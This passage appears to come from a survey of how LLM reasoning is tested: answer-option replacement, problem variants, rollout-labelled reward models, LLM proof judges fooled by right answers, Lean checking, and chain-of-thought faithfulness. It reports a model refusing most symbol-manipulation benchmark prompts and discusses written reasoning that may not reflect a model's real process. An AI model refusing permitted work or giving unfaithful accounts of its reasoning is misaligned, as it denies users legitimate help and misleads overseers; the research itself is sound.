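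Removing the answer options from a multiple-choice question prevents a model from eliminating options or working backwards from one. The model can still recall the correct answer or reach it with a false rule.

### Replacing the correct option

To make recall harder, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, kept the options but replaced the correct one in every question with "None of the other answers". A model can no longer recognise the right answer from memory, and is supposed to reject all the others. These are some of the results on the English version of MMLU:

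| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so it must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others". Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that this option is usually wrong in exams, and models may have learned this. A drop in accuracy can therefore come from models having learned to avoid the option as well as from their relying on recall.

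The replacement also creates new ways to answer correctly without sound reasoning. Since the new option is always correct, a model that picked it every time would score 100%. A model that miscalculates and doesn't find its result among the options will also pick the new one, as GPT-4o may have done with "Something else" on the story questions.

Raman and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by making "none" the correct answer to only one in k questions. In their tests, reasoning models that saw only the options chose "none" 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. They seemed to treat the missing question as a trick. So the wording can make some models more likely to choose "none" and others less likely.

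In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) again found that scores dropped less for models trained for reasoning than for others. In 2025, the team had interpreted larger drops on questions asked in their original language as a sign of memorisation, but in their summary of the 2026 paper, they describe the differences between languages as minimal.

### Answers that are hard to guess

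A test without multiple-choice options can still have answers that are easy to guess. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author helped create FrontierMath's hardest tier, reports that, to prevent guessing, each answer had to be a single exact number of some 20 digits or more. A random guess at such a number has almost no chance of being right, compared with a chance of one in 1,000 on the AIME and one in four on many multiple-choice tests.

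Asking about a large case can also expose a false pattern. For example, when every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the false rule that each new point doubles the number of regions gives 524,288 regions for 20 points, but the correct maximum is 5,036.

A solver can get an intricate answer right by relying on a true pattern it hasn't proved. For example, the sums of the first one, two, three and four odd numbers are 1, 4, 9 and 16. A solver who guesses that the sums are always squares can give the 21-digit sum of the first 12,345,678,901 odd numbers without knowing why the pattern holds. Epoch AI's reviewers found that o3-mini-high reached some of its correct answers on FrontierMath through unproved conjectures of this kind. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls intricate answers only a partial defence, because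 nobody checks the reasoning behind them.

The same problem arises in research mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes HorizonMath, a benchmark that accepts a formula if its value matches a number the testers have calculated to high precision. An LLM judge rejects formulas that merely contain the number or search for it numerically. Even so, accepted formulas are best regarded as conjectures until someone proves them, according to HorizonMath's own description.

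### Requiring several variants

A tester can also require a model to solve several variants of a problem to get credit for it. If an unsound attempt succeeds with probability 0.25 and the attempts are independent, all three succeed with probability 0.25³, or about 0.016, when there are three variants. In the previous section, a model with 80% accuracy, a guess rate of 0.25 and no slips solved 73% of the problems soundly. If it had to solve three variants of each problem, it would get credit for about 74% of them, which is close to V.

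Giving credit only when a model gets all three variants of a question right penalizes slips more heavily. A model that loses the mark on 10% of the questions it solves soundly will get all three variants right only 73% of the time (0.9³).

The calculation also fails if the unsound attempts aren't independent, because a wrong rule that fits all the variants succeeds every time. Suppose a model uses such a rule on 20% of the problems it doesn't solve soundly and guesses on the rest, with a 25% chance of getting each variant right. On these problems, it gets all three variants right with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25³, or about 0.21. Adding more variants that the wrong rules also fit can't bring this below 0.20.

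The pupil could pass a three-variant test made up of 16/64, 19/95 and 26/65, and Benny could pass any number of decimal multiplications. Variants therefore have to be questions on which the sound rule and its rivals give different answers. The table compares the sound rule with three rivals:

| Rule | 16/64 | 19/95 | 12/24 | 26/65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the largest common factor | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
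| Strike out the shared digit | 1/4 | 1/5 | **1/4** | 2/5 |
| Count how many whole times the top goes into the bottom, and write 1 over that | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/2 | **1/2** |
| Always answer 1/4, from memory | 1/4 | **1/4** | **1/4** | **1/4** |

Wrong answers are in bold. The first two questions don't distinguish the sound rule from striking or counting, though 19/95 does catch a pupil who has memorised an answer. Only 12/24 exposes the striking rule, and only 26/65 exposes the counting rule. Together, these two questions expose all three rival methods, so they are a better test than the first two.

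### An audit of the test itself

*Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a "protocol-level identifiability audit", which a tester can carry out before running any model. The tester lists the possible policies (fixed rules for answering every question) and marks which have the property of interest. The tester then checks whether the planned questions can reveal whether a policy has that property.

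Luo and colleagues prove that a test's answers can reveal whether a policy has a property exactly when any two policies that differ in the property answer at least one question differently. If two such policies gave the same answer to every question, a tester relying on the answers would reach the same verdict on both and be wrong about one. Repeating the questions wouldn't help, because both policies would keep giving the same answers. If no such pair exists, policies that give the same answers never differ in the property, so the tester can infer it from the answers.

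The audit used logic questions with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". Each question had an original version, a version with an edit that changed the correct answer, and a version with an edit that left it the same. The letters standing for the answers were assigned in six ways, and the model's choice was recorded either from the text it wrote or from the probabilities it gave to the candidate answers. This made 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 possible observations per question.

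The list had one ideal policy and six flawed ones, such as never changing the answer after an edit, or changing it after every edit. All seven look identical when tested only on the original version. Two well-chosen observations out of the 36 were enough to separate the ideal policy from the other six. One came from the edit that changes the correct answer and the other from the edit that doesn't.

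Luo and colleagues then tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered 62.0% of the original versions correctly. They also answered the changed version correctly and kept their answer after the irrelevant edit in only 32.4% of cases. The second figure is bound to be lower because it requires success on three versions instead of one.

In a smaller experiment with the same models, 232 cases had a correct original answer. The models kept that answer in 91.8% of these cases after an irrelevant edit, but gave the new correct answer in only 16.8% after a relevant one, so they often didn't respond to the change. However, the new correct answer was always "unknown", and a tendency to avoid that word could explain some of the failures.

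The audit's guarantee covers only the policies on the list. A pupil who had memorised the answers to 12/24 and 26/65 would pass the two-question test, and the teacher would need another fraction to catch this pupil. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that adding a policy may require more observations.

### Changing the numbers or the conditions

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test based on variants, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. A model that had memorised the original answer would now be wrong, but one that had memorised the sequence of operations would still be right, whether or not it understood why the operations work.

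Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of variants. Accuracy fell much more, by up to 65%, when the team added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two models, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The team suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

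A model can still use a memorised method when a problem's numbers change, so Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) also changed the problems' conditions in *MATH-Perturb*. They wrote two variants of each of 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The original method works on the simple variant but not on the hard one, even though the hard one is worded much like the original problem. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones.

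In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and third presenters must each sit next to the second. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 choices work and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right answer in half of 20 trials. In some of the other trials, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

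### When the new questions are harder

A model may score lower on variants only because they are harder. Huang and colleagues say that their hard variants are more difficult than the originals, so some of o1-mini's 16-point drop would be expected even from a model that reasons well but sometimes makes mistakes.

The wrong answers can help separate the two explanations. Difficulty tends to produce varied errors, whereas a false rule produces a particular one, such as 1/12 for the presenters or 1/4 for 12/24. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. Those percentages are rough because they represent only eight and five solutions, but they suggest that memorised methods caused some of the errors, though not most.

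Statistics can also control for a known source of difficulty. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) noticed that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic were larger on average than those in the original problems. They retested 20 of the open models, all older ones with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight.

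For these eight models, they measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding their base-10 logarithms, so a question containing 10 and 1,000 scores 1 + 3 = 4. They then estimated the effect of being a variant while holding this measure constant and allowing each template its own difficulty. The effect was no longer significant in four of the eight.

Długosz and colleagues also let models write a short program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with these prompts or with two others that asked for reworded answers in plain language. For phi-2, the drop persisted with the plain-language prompts and disappeared only when the model wrote a program, which suggests that phi-2 could set up the calculation but not carry it out. For two of the five, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, they found no better explanation of the original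 drop than learned patterns. The non-significant results rule out the conclusion that all these models had failed to reason, although a test with only 100 original problems could miss a small effect.

Length also makes problems harder, and multiplying the accuracy on single problems gives a baseline for its effect. In *Scheherazade*, Miner, Takashima and colleagues (2024) chained GSM8K problems so that the result of one determined a number in the next. GPT-4o solved 97.1% of single problems. If chaining only added more problems, GPT-4o should have solved about 0.971¹⁰, or 75%, of chains of ten. It solved 50% when it could work through the problems in order and 5.5% when each problem depended on a later one. Length alone doesn't explain these results, but the chains also used long, unusual "if … otherwise" sentences, which could be hard to follow even for a model that reasons well about each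 problem.

One GSM-Symbolic test adds irrelevant remarks to questions, but a remark that seems relevant may change what the question means. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original remarks had never been released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. GPT-5.5 checked whether they were irrelevant and rejected most of them. One rejected remark was that three of a player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the score.

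With all the remarks, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. With only the 117 that passed the check, it dropped by 0 to 2 points, which could be due to chance. A second, less strict checker kept 36% of the remarks and gave a similar result. The check may have kept the easiest remarks, and some mistakes, such as not counting a small kiwi as a kiwi, are hard to blame on ambiguity. Even so, the original drop is poor evidence about the reasoning of these newer models.

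### Variants and the models of 2026

Other tests still find large drops in some 2026 models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote AIME problems with 13 transformations of the text, such as arranging it vertically. Accuracy dropped by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some smaller open models. Accuracy also dropped by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. A refusal scores zero, but it isn't evidence of bad mathematical reasoning.

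Strong models with the same original score can also differ sharply on variants. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), models predicted the output of 684 short programs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got about 99% right on the original inputs. On new inputs to the same programs, Gemini stayed at 99%, but GPT-5.2 dropped to roughly 80%. Some of the new inputs may have been harder, but Gemini's result shows that a model of this level could handle them.

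*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a competition that labels solved problems by testing models on rewritten versions. If a model always solves the original problem, the organisers measure its accuracy on seven kinds of rewrite, including new names, typos and an added contradiction. They label the problem "robust" for that model if the largest drop in accuracy from the original is at most 10 points, and "spurious" if it is at least 25 points.

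Using the largest drop makes the "spurious" label sensitive to ordinary slips. Suppose a model reasons soundly but makes a slip in 5% of its attempts, and the testers run four attempts on each of seven kinds of rewrite. One slip lowers accuracy on that kind of rewrite by 25 points, and the chance of at least one slip in the 28 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. More attempts per kind of rewrite would reduce this problem. Without them, the label can show that a success is fragile, but not that it rested on unsound reasoning.

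### Checking the states along the way

In some tasks, a program can check the work at every stage without reading any reasoning. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) contains 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, such as sudoku, in which the solver fills in a grid according to fixed rules. A separate program has verified that each puzzle has exactly one solution. The answer is a whole grid, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. Solutions are also rarely published, which makes recall less likely. After each move, a program can check the grid and identify any broken rule and the cells involved.

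Waugh tested 51 models in two ways. In the first, a model had to give all its moves at once. In the second, it could make a few moves, ask the program to check for errors, and correct them. On the 84 puzzles that GPT-5.2 attempted both ways at its highest reasoning setting, it solved 20.2% in one go and 56.0% with checking.

The higher score is weaker evidence of deduction, because checking lets a model use trial and error. Half of the attempts with checking took 29 turns or more, and the longest took 1,221.

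Even without trial and error, the program only detects broken rules. If a model puts a 5 in a sudoku cell where the solution has a 7, the program accepts it as long as there is no other 5 in the same row, column or block. The mistake may not be detected until many moves later. Comparing each move with the stored solution would catch it immediately, but would still accept a 7 that the model guessed. The puzzle has only one solution, so the 7 follows from the clues whether or not the model worked it out. Checking the grid alone therefore can't distinguish a deduction from a guess.

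## Can reasoning be checked without a reference solution?

A tester has to judge the model's reasons to tell whether it deduced a 7 in a sudoku grid or guessed it. When a program generates the problem, it can also supply the correct intermediate values. For most other problems, either nobody has written a worked solution or the model used a different method from the expert's. Researchers have built several substitutes for reference solutions, but some still need the reference answer, and others work much better with a reference solution.

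### Labelling a step by how often it leads to the right answer

To produce PRM800K, people had to read 75,000 solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the readers with a language model that finishes other models' solutions, which they call a completer. They labelled each step as follows:

1. They cut the solution off after that step.
2. The completer wrote eight continuations, or rollouts, each ending in an answer.
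3. A program compared the eight answers with the reference answer.

The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any rollout does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Math-Shepherd labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, without human judgements of the steps.

They then trained a process reward model on the hard labels and used it to pick the best of 256 solutions to each problem. With solutions from DeepSeek-67B, the picks had the right answer on 47.0% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 45.4% for a majority vote. The labels therefore helped a little in finding right answers, but this comparison can't show whether the reward model can detect an invalid step.

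There is reason to doubt that rollouts can check reasoning, because Math-Shepherd defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A step can have that potential without being valid. After "strike out both sixes", a completer will almost certainly continue with 1/4, so the pupil's false rule gets a perfect label on 16/64. On 12/24 the same rule would get a bad label, at least if the completer carries on from 1/4, which is the wrong answer there. Rollouts therefore have the same weakness at the level of individual steps that answer accuracy has for whole solutions.

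Hard labels are especially likely to count a bad step as good. Suppose a step is worthless, but each rollout from it still has a 25% chance of reaching the right answer. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, and the step is therefore labeled good, is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. With a 5% chance per rollout, it is still 34%. Math-Shepherd uses hard labels for convenience, because they fit the standard way of training a language model, and it acknowledges that its definition of quality introduces some noise.

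Valid steps can also be labeled bad. If a problem is so hard that the completer solves it only 5% of the time from a valid first step, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the step is labeled bad. A stronger completer would make this mistake less often, but it would also be better at correcting wrong steps, so more of them would be labeled good.

### Asking a model to grade the proof

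An LLM judge evaluates the argument itself, so it doesn't need a final answer to compare. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofAutoGrader, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark olympiad proofs out of 7. For 14 public models, the correlation between ProofAutoGrader's average marks and human experts' average marks was 0.96 on 30 easier problems and 0.93 on 30 harder ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87 on the harder problems.

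Correlations this high make the grader useful for ranking models, but they are weaker evidence that its marks for single proofs are accurate. If its mark for one proof is typically 2 points too high or too low, at random, its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by only 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. A constant error also doesn't affect the correlation, so a grader that gave every model two points too many could still have a correlation of 1.

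ProofAutoGrader also relies on a reference solution, which it receives with every proof, along with marking guidelines. Luong and colleagues tested models without either on 1,000 proofs that experts had sorted into four roughly equal groups, from correct to incorrect. The most accurate model, o3, chose the right group 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 44.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Even with the reference solution, ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down unconventional but correct proofs, so Luong and colleagues recommend that people confirm individual grades.

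Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much each kind of help contributes. Experts marked 435 proofs by three models out of 7, and o3 then marked the same proofs with different materials:

| What o3 received besides the problem and the proof | Average error, in points | Marks within one point of the experts' | Average mark compared with the experts' |
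|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 49.5% | 0.92 too high |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | 0.48 too high |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | 0.38 too low |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | 0.01 too low |

With both, the average error fell to 0.93 when the mark was the median of five runs. Ma and colleagues call this version ProofGrader. For comparison, when more than one expert marked the same proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

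The marking scheme helped most, but it depended on the reference solution, which a language model had used to write it. The experts had also used this scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its marks moved further from the experts' marks, so some of ProofGrader's accuracy comes from using the same scheme as the experts to divide the points.

Gao and colleagues had found the opposite for CFE-Bench, where judges did better without the reference solution. But their judges had the target values instead and only had to decide whether the final values were right, which doesn't work for a proof because it has no such values.

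Without help, o3 overscored the worst proofs the most, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. A search for false positives has to catch these proofs.

ProofGrader marks too high about as often as it marks too low. It gives too much credit to proofs that follow the layout of the marking scheme or use advanced methods, even when a central claim is false, and it sometimes treats a fatal error as a small gap. It gives too little credit when it deducts points for an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, deducts twice for the same flaw, or requires justification for something trivial. The choice of judge also affects the marks. With the same materials, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average but was nearly unbiased on o3's.

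### Newer judges without a reference

Models tested in 2026 judge proofs without a reference solution better than earlier models did. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) gave six models olympiad proofs that experts had graded and asked only whether each proof was correct. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so guessing gives 50%. The models' averages ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

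Testers also have less reason to trust an accepted proof when fewer of the proofs being judged are sound. Suppose a judge makes the wrong decision on 12.3% of correct proofs and 12.3% of flawed ones. If 80% of the proofs are correct, about 97% of those it accepts will be correct. If only 20% are correct, as may happen with very hard problems, the figure drops to 64%.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected the results. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 by 27.3%, because the model rejected many correct proofs. When judges accepted flawed proofs, they often repeated the faulty argument and approved it, or filled in a missing argument themselves and approved the proof as if it had included that argument. Naik and colleagues made use of this second habit in a prompt that asks the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repairs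 were more than trivial. They combined specialised prompts like this one with general prompts in a set of 12 calls, and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. This raised the balanced accuracy of the smaller models by up to 9.1%.

Finding the faulty step is harder than rejecting the proof. *Reasoning Jury* also tests judges on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to competition problems in which people labelled every step. Claude Opus 4.6 found only 62.5% of the faulty steps. GPT-5.4 did considerably better, and three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open model, also beat Opus once their findings were merged. Combining judges helped mainly because one copy found errors that another had missed, but it can't help with an error that every copy misses.

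Well-written reasoning can also persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if answers to factual and mathematical questions were correct, with and without the reasoning behind them. On one set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%, so it used the reasoning to find mistakes, although it also rejected more correct answers. Judges that were better at answering the questions themselves were generally harder to mislead. But even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model.

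### Scores that need no reference at all

In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose a score that combines several signals. A verifier estimates whether each step is valid and whether the steps support the answer. The tester then edits important steps to see whether the answer changes as expected, and runs the model repeatedly to see whether its answers and arguments stay the same. The score is a weighted geometric mean, so it falls to nearly zero if any one signal does. An ordinary average of three signals at 0.9 and one at zero would still be 0.68.

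Shukla and colleagues describe a method and a planned study but report no results. They recognise that repeated agreement can come from a repeated misconception. The pupil who always strikes out matching digits would give the same answer and the same argument every time, and would change the answer whenever somebody changed a digit. Only the automatic verifier's check of that step could expose the mistake, so the score depends on the verifier rejecting the false rule.

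### Right answers that mislead the judge

Most tests of judges include many flawed solutions with wrong answers. A judge can reject those by solving the problem and comparing answers, without reading the steps. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, removed this shortcut with a dataset called VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". It contains 1,001 solutions to school and competition problems in mathematics. All of them end in the answer to the original problem, and each has one of four planted flaws:

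| Flaw | How the team produced it | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Removed a fact from the question | The question no longer gives the size of a class, but the solution starts from 24 students |
| Missing reasoning | Deleted an essential step | A solution about a bicycle trip goes from "40 miles remain" to "25 miles between stops" without subtracting 15 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | A solution subtracts 33 hours from 52 before it has worked out the numbers that make up the 33 |
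| Circular reasoning | Had Gemini 3 Flash assert the answer in academic language | The number of trucks is "axiomatically mandated to be 20" |

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions to give 3 only for flawless work. Sun and colleagues counted any grade below 3 for a flawed solution as a success. The models also solved the original problems, graded sound solutions, and graded flawed solutions with wrong answers. A group of 195 people in the United States did all four tasks with a smaller set of school problems.

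| | Solved the problem | Accepted sound solutions | Rejected flawed solutions with wrong answers | Rejected flawed solutions with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | at least 94.7% | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% | 25.2% to 83.4% |
| People | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

In the last column, o1 scored lowest, GPT-5 scored 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Newer models were generally better, but even Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to one in six flawed solutions. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the solutions with wrong answers, so judges might have recognised its style. Sun and colleagues therefore had it write 240 more that imitated the style of the sound solutions, and the five models they retested still rejected between 89% and 99.6% of them.

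People were only 6.3 points worse at catching these flaws than at solving problems, whereas the gap for some models was more than 40 points. This doesn't mean people are better graders, because they worked only on school problems, while the models were also tested on competition problems, which were harder for them to grade. People also rejected 17% of the sound solutions, and a grader who readily rejects solutions will catch more flaws. The average of the scores for sound solutions and for flawed ones with right answers is 79% for people, at least 87% for Claude Fable 5, and at most 61% for o1.

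Process reward models have the same weakness, even though they are built to judge steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. Sun and colleagues suspect that rollout labels are part of the cause. A strong completer can fill a gap or reorder jumbled steps and still reach the right answer, so the faulty step gets a good label.

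### Does the answer sway the verdict?

Sun and colleagues think judges work out the answer, see that it matches, and then excuse the steps. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. DeepSeek R1 wrote that the solution about the bicycle trip never mentioned the 15 miles, but that the student must have used the number "internally". Another language model sorted such reactions into types, and excuses and oversights largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. But its labels matched human labels only about three-quarters of the time.

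A model's written reasons may not be its real ones, so the team also examined the internal activity of four open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, to tell valid from invalid reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, it was right 89% of the time on solutions the model had graded correctly, but less than half the time on flawed solutions the model had accepted. The probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the solution's validity, since the two matched in all its training examples. But a second probe, also trained on flawed solutions the model had accepted, did little better than chance on such solutions. This suggests the model had no clear internal record of those flaws.

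The most direct evidence comes from an intervention called causal patching. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and copied each one with the final answer raised by one. They ran the model on the copy, recorded the model's internal activity at the answer, and inserted that activity while the model read the original. The text still had the right answer, but the model now processed it as a wrong one. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed from valid to invalid, depending on the model.

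The answer therefore affects the verdict, as it should to some extent, because even a judge who checks every line should reject a solution with a wrong answer. The experiment would show a bias against careful reading only if the judge missed the planted flaw before the patch and identified it afterwards. The judges' reasoning did shift this way, according to the language model that sorted it, but the same doubts about that model's labels apply. The team also couldn't run the experiment on closed models such as Claude Fable 5, so the experiment can't explain those models' errors.

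### When is a missing step an error?

VAIR's percentages also depend on whether its flaws deserve a lower mark. The windmill proof omits the fact that each side keeps the same number of points, and mathematicians still accept it. Readers can easily supply a missing step such as 40 − 15 = 25. People were close to chance at catching missing steps, and all nine models also did badly. Perhaps both people and models read carelessly, or perhaps many readers don't regard such an omission as an error.

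The grading instructions are consistent with the second explanation. They include a worked example of shuffled steps and one of a missing premise, each with a low grade. For missing steps, the only guidance is the phrase "logical leaps" in one grade's description, with no example of how big a leap has to be to count.

Whether shuffled steps count as a flaw in reasoning is also debatable. If every line is true and the reader can put them in order, the solution contains a complete argument, badly presented. GPT-5.4's assessment of one shuffled solution fits this view. It described the order as "not ideal" but identified no real logical flaw. The assessment still broke the marking instructions, which required a score of 1 out of 3 for shuffled solutions. That is a fault in a judge, but a different one from failing to detect an invalid argument.

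Even the circular solution about the trucks contains a correct check of the answer. The question says that Jeff has twice as many cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in all. Alongside its invented principles, the solution states that 20 is the only whole number that gives 60 when added to its double. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks on the ground that this statement amounts to the equation t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues classify this as a rationalisation because the student never wrote the equation, but a teacher might reasonably give some credit.

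A missing premise is harder to excuse, because the solution uses a number that appears nowhere in the question. Judges also miss plain falsehoods, including most of the misstated rules that Gull and colleagues planted in engineering solutions. So although VAIR's exact percentages are open to dispute, judges do overlook real errors when the answer is right.

### Letting a computer check every step

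A formal proof can be checked without anyone judging its steps. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, the author states a theorem precisely and derives it from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. Lean's kernel, a small and heavily scrutinised program, checks every step against fixed logical rules. It needs no reference solution because the same rules apply to any method, however unusual, and fluent prose doesn't affect the result.

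*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a formal statement: for all real numbers a, b and c, if a > b and b > c, then a > c. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a proof to mark a gap to fill later. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof therefore has to check that it contains no such gaps or extra assumptions.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was checked without a reference solution, since nobody had proved the conjecture before. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could read. The next day, after several independent checks,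 the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

This kind of check brings the guess rate very close to zero, because the kernel checks the proof itself and a model can't pass by guessing the answer. But the kernel checks the proof only against the statement written in Lean, so somebody has to make sure that statement matches the intended problem.

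Fractions show how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. Lean treats plain numerals as natural numbers by default, and division of natural numbers drops the remainder. This makes 12/24 and 1/4 both equal 0, so Lean will confirm the pupil's wrong answer that 12/24 = 1/4. The proof is valid, but the statement isn't about fractions. If the author specifies rational numbers, Lean rejects the equation.

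Experts can carefully read the formal statement of a famous conjecture and the definitions behind it, but a tester who wants to check thousands of ordinary reasoning traces needs software to translate them into formal statements. These translators make mistakes that are hard to notice. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that people had judged error-free and had a language model make each one false. They then ran both versions through eight translators, which should keep a false step false, and had another program try to prove or refute the results in Lean.

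Four specialised translators often turned false steps into true statements. In one step, which involved a number x with 3ˣ = 5, the original 45 had been changed to 51. The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Among the specialised translators, Goedel handled valid steps best but also made the most silent corrections of this kind on the three harder problem sets. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer. The test doesn't detect mistranslations that leave a true statement true or a false one false, so the real number of unfaithful translations may be higher.

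A translated step can also pass the check because of a proof the model never gave. If the pupil writes "strike out the sixes, so 16/64 = 1/4", a translator may keep only the equation. The equation is true for rational numbers, and an automatic prover will find its own proof of it. To expose the error, the translator would have to state the pupil's rule, that striking out a shared digit never changes a fraction's value. Lean could then refute the rule with the counterexample 12/24.

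Outside mathematics and parts of computer science, reasoning usually has no agreed formal statement to check. Lean could confirm the arithmetic in the metal-fatigue calculation from the first section, but not whether 10⁶ or 10⁷ cycles is the right limit for the material. The model confused amplitude with frequency in the violin question, and a checker could catch this only if somebody had first written the relevant physics as axioms. A doctor's diagnosis depends on incomplete evidence, so it doesn't follow from the patient's record by logical rules.

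A checked proof doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have found it by working out why the theorem holds, adapting a proof from its training data, or trying thousands of variations until the kernel accepted one. The theorem is equally certain in each case, but how well we would expect the model to do on its next problem depends on which method it used.

### Does a valid trace show how the model reached its answer?

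Ordinary traces have the same limitation. Even a perfect judge of validity can't tell from the text whether a trace is faithful, and the evidence on how often traces are faithful is mixed.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three explanations of why models often do better when they write out steps. The reasoning may take place in the text itself. It may take place in the network's hidden states, which the text only partly reports. Or the extra words may help by giving the network more computation, regardless of their content. Wang argues that researchers should assume the reasoning is in the hidden states unless they have evidence for another explanation.

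Several of the experiments Wang reviews are evidence against the view that models reason through the text they write. In some reasoning models, researchers could tell from the hidden states whether an answer would be correct before the model had written out the reasoning for it. Using this signal to stop the model early reduced accuracy little or not at all. In another experiment, adjusting a small number of internal features improved a model's reasoning without any written steps. On some tasks, meaningless filler preserved much of the benefit of a chain of thought, which supports the explanation that a chain of thought helps by giving the model extra computation.

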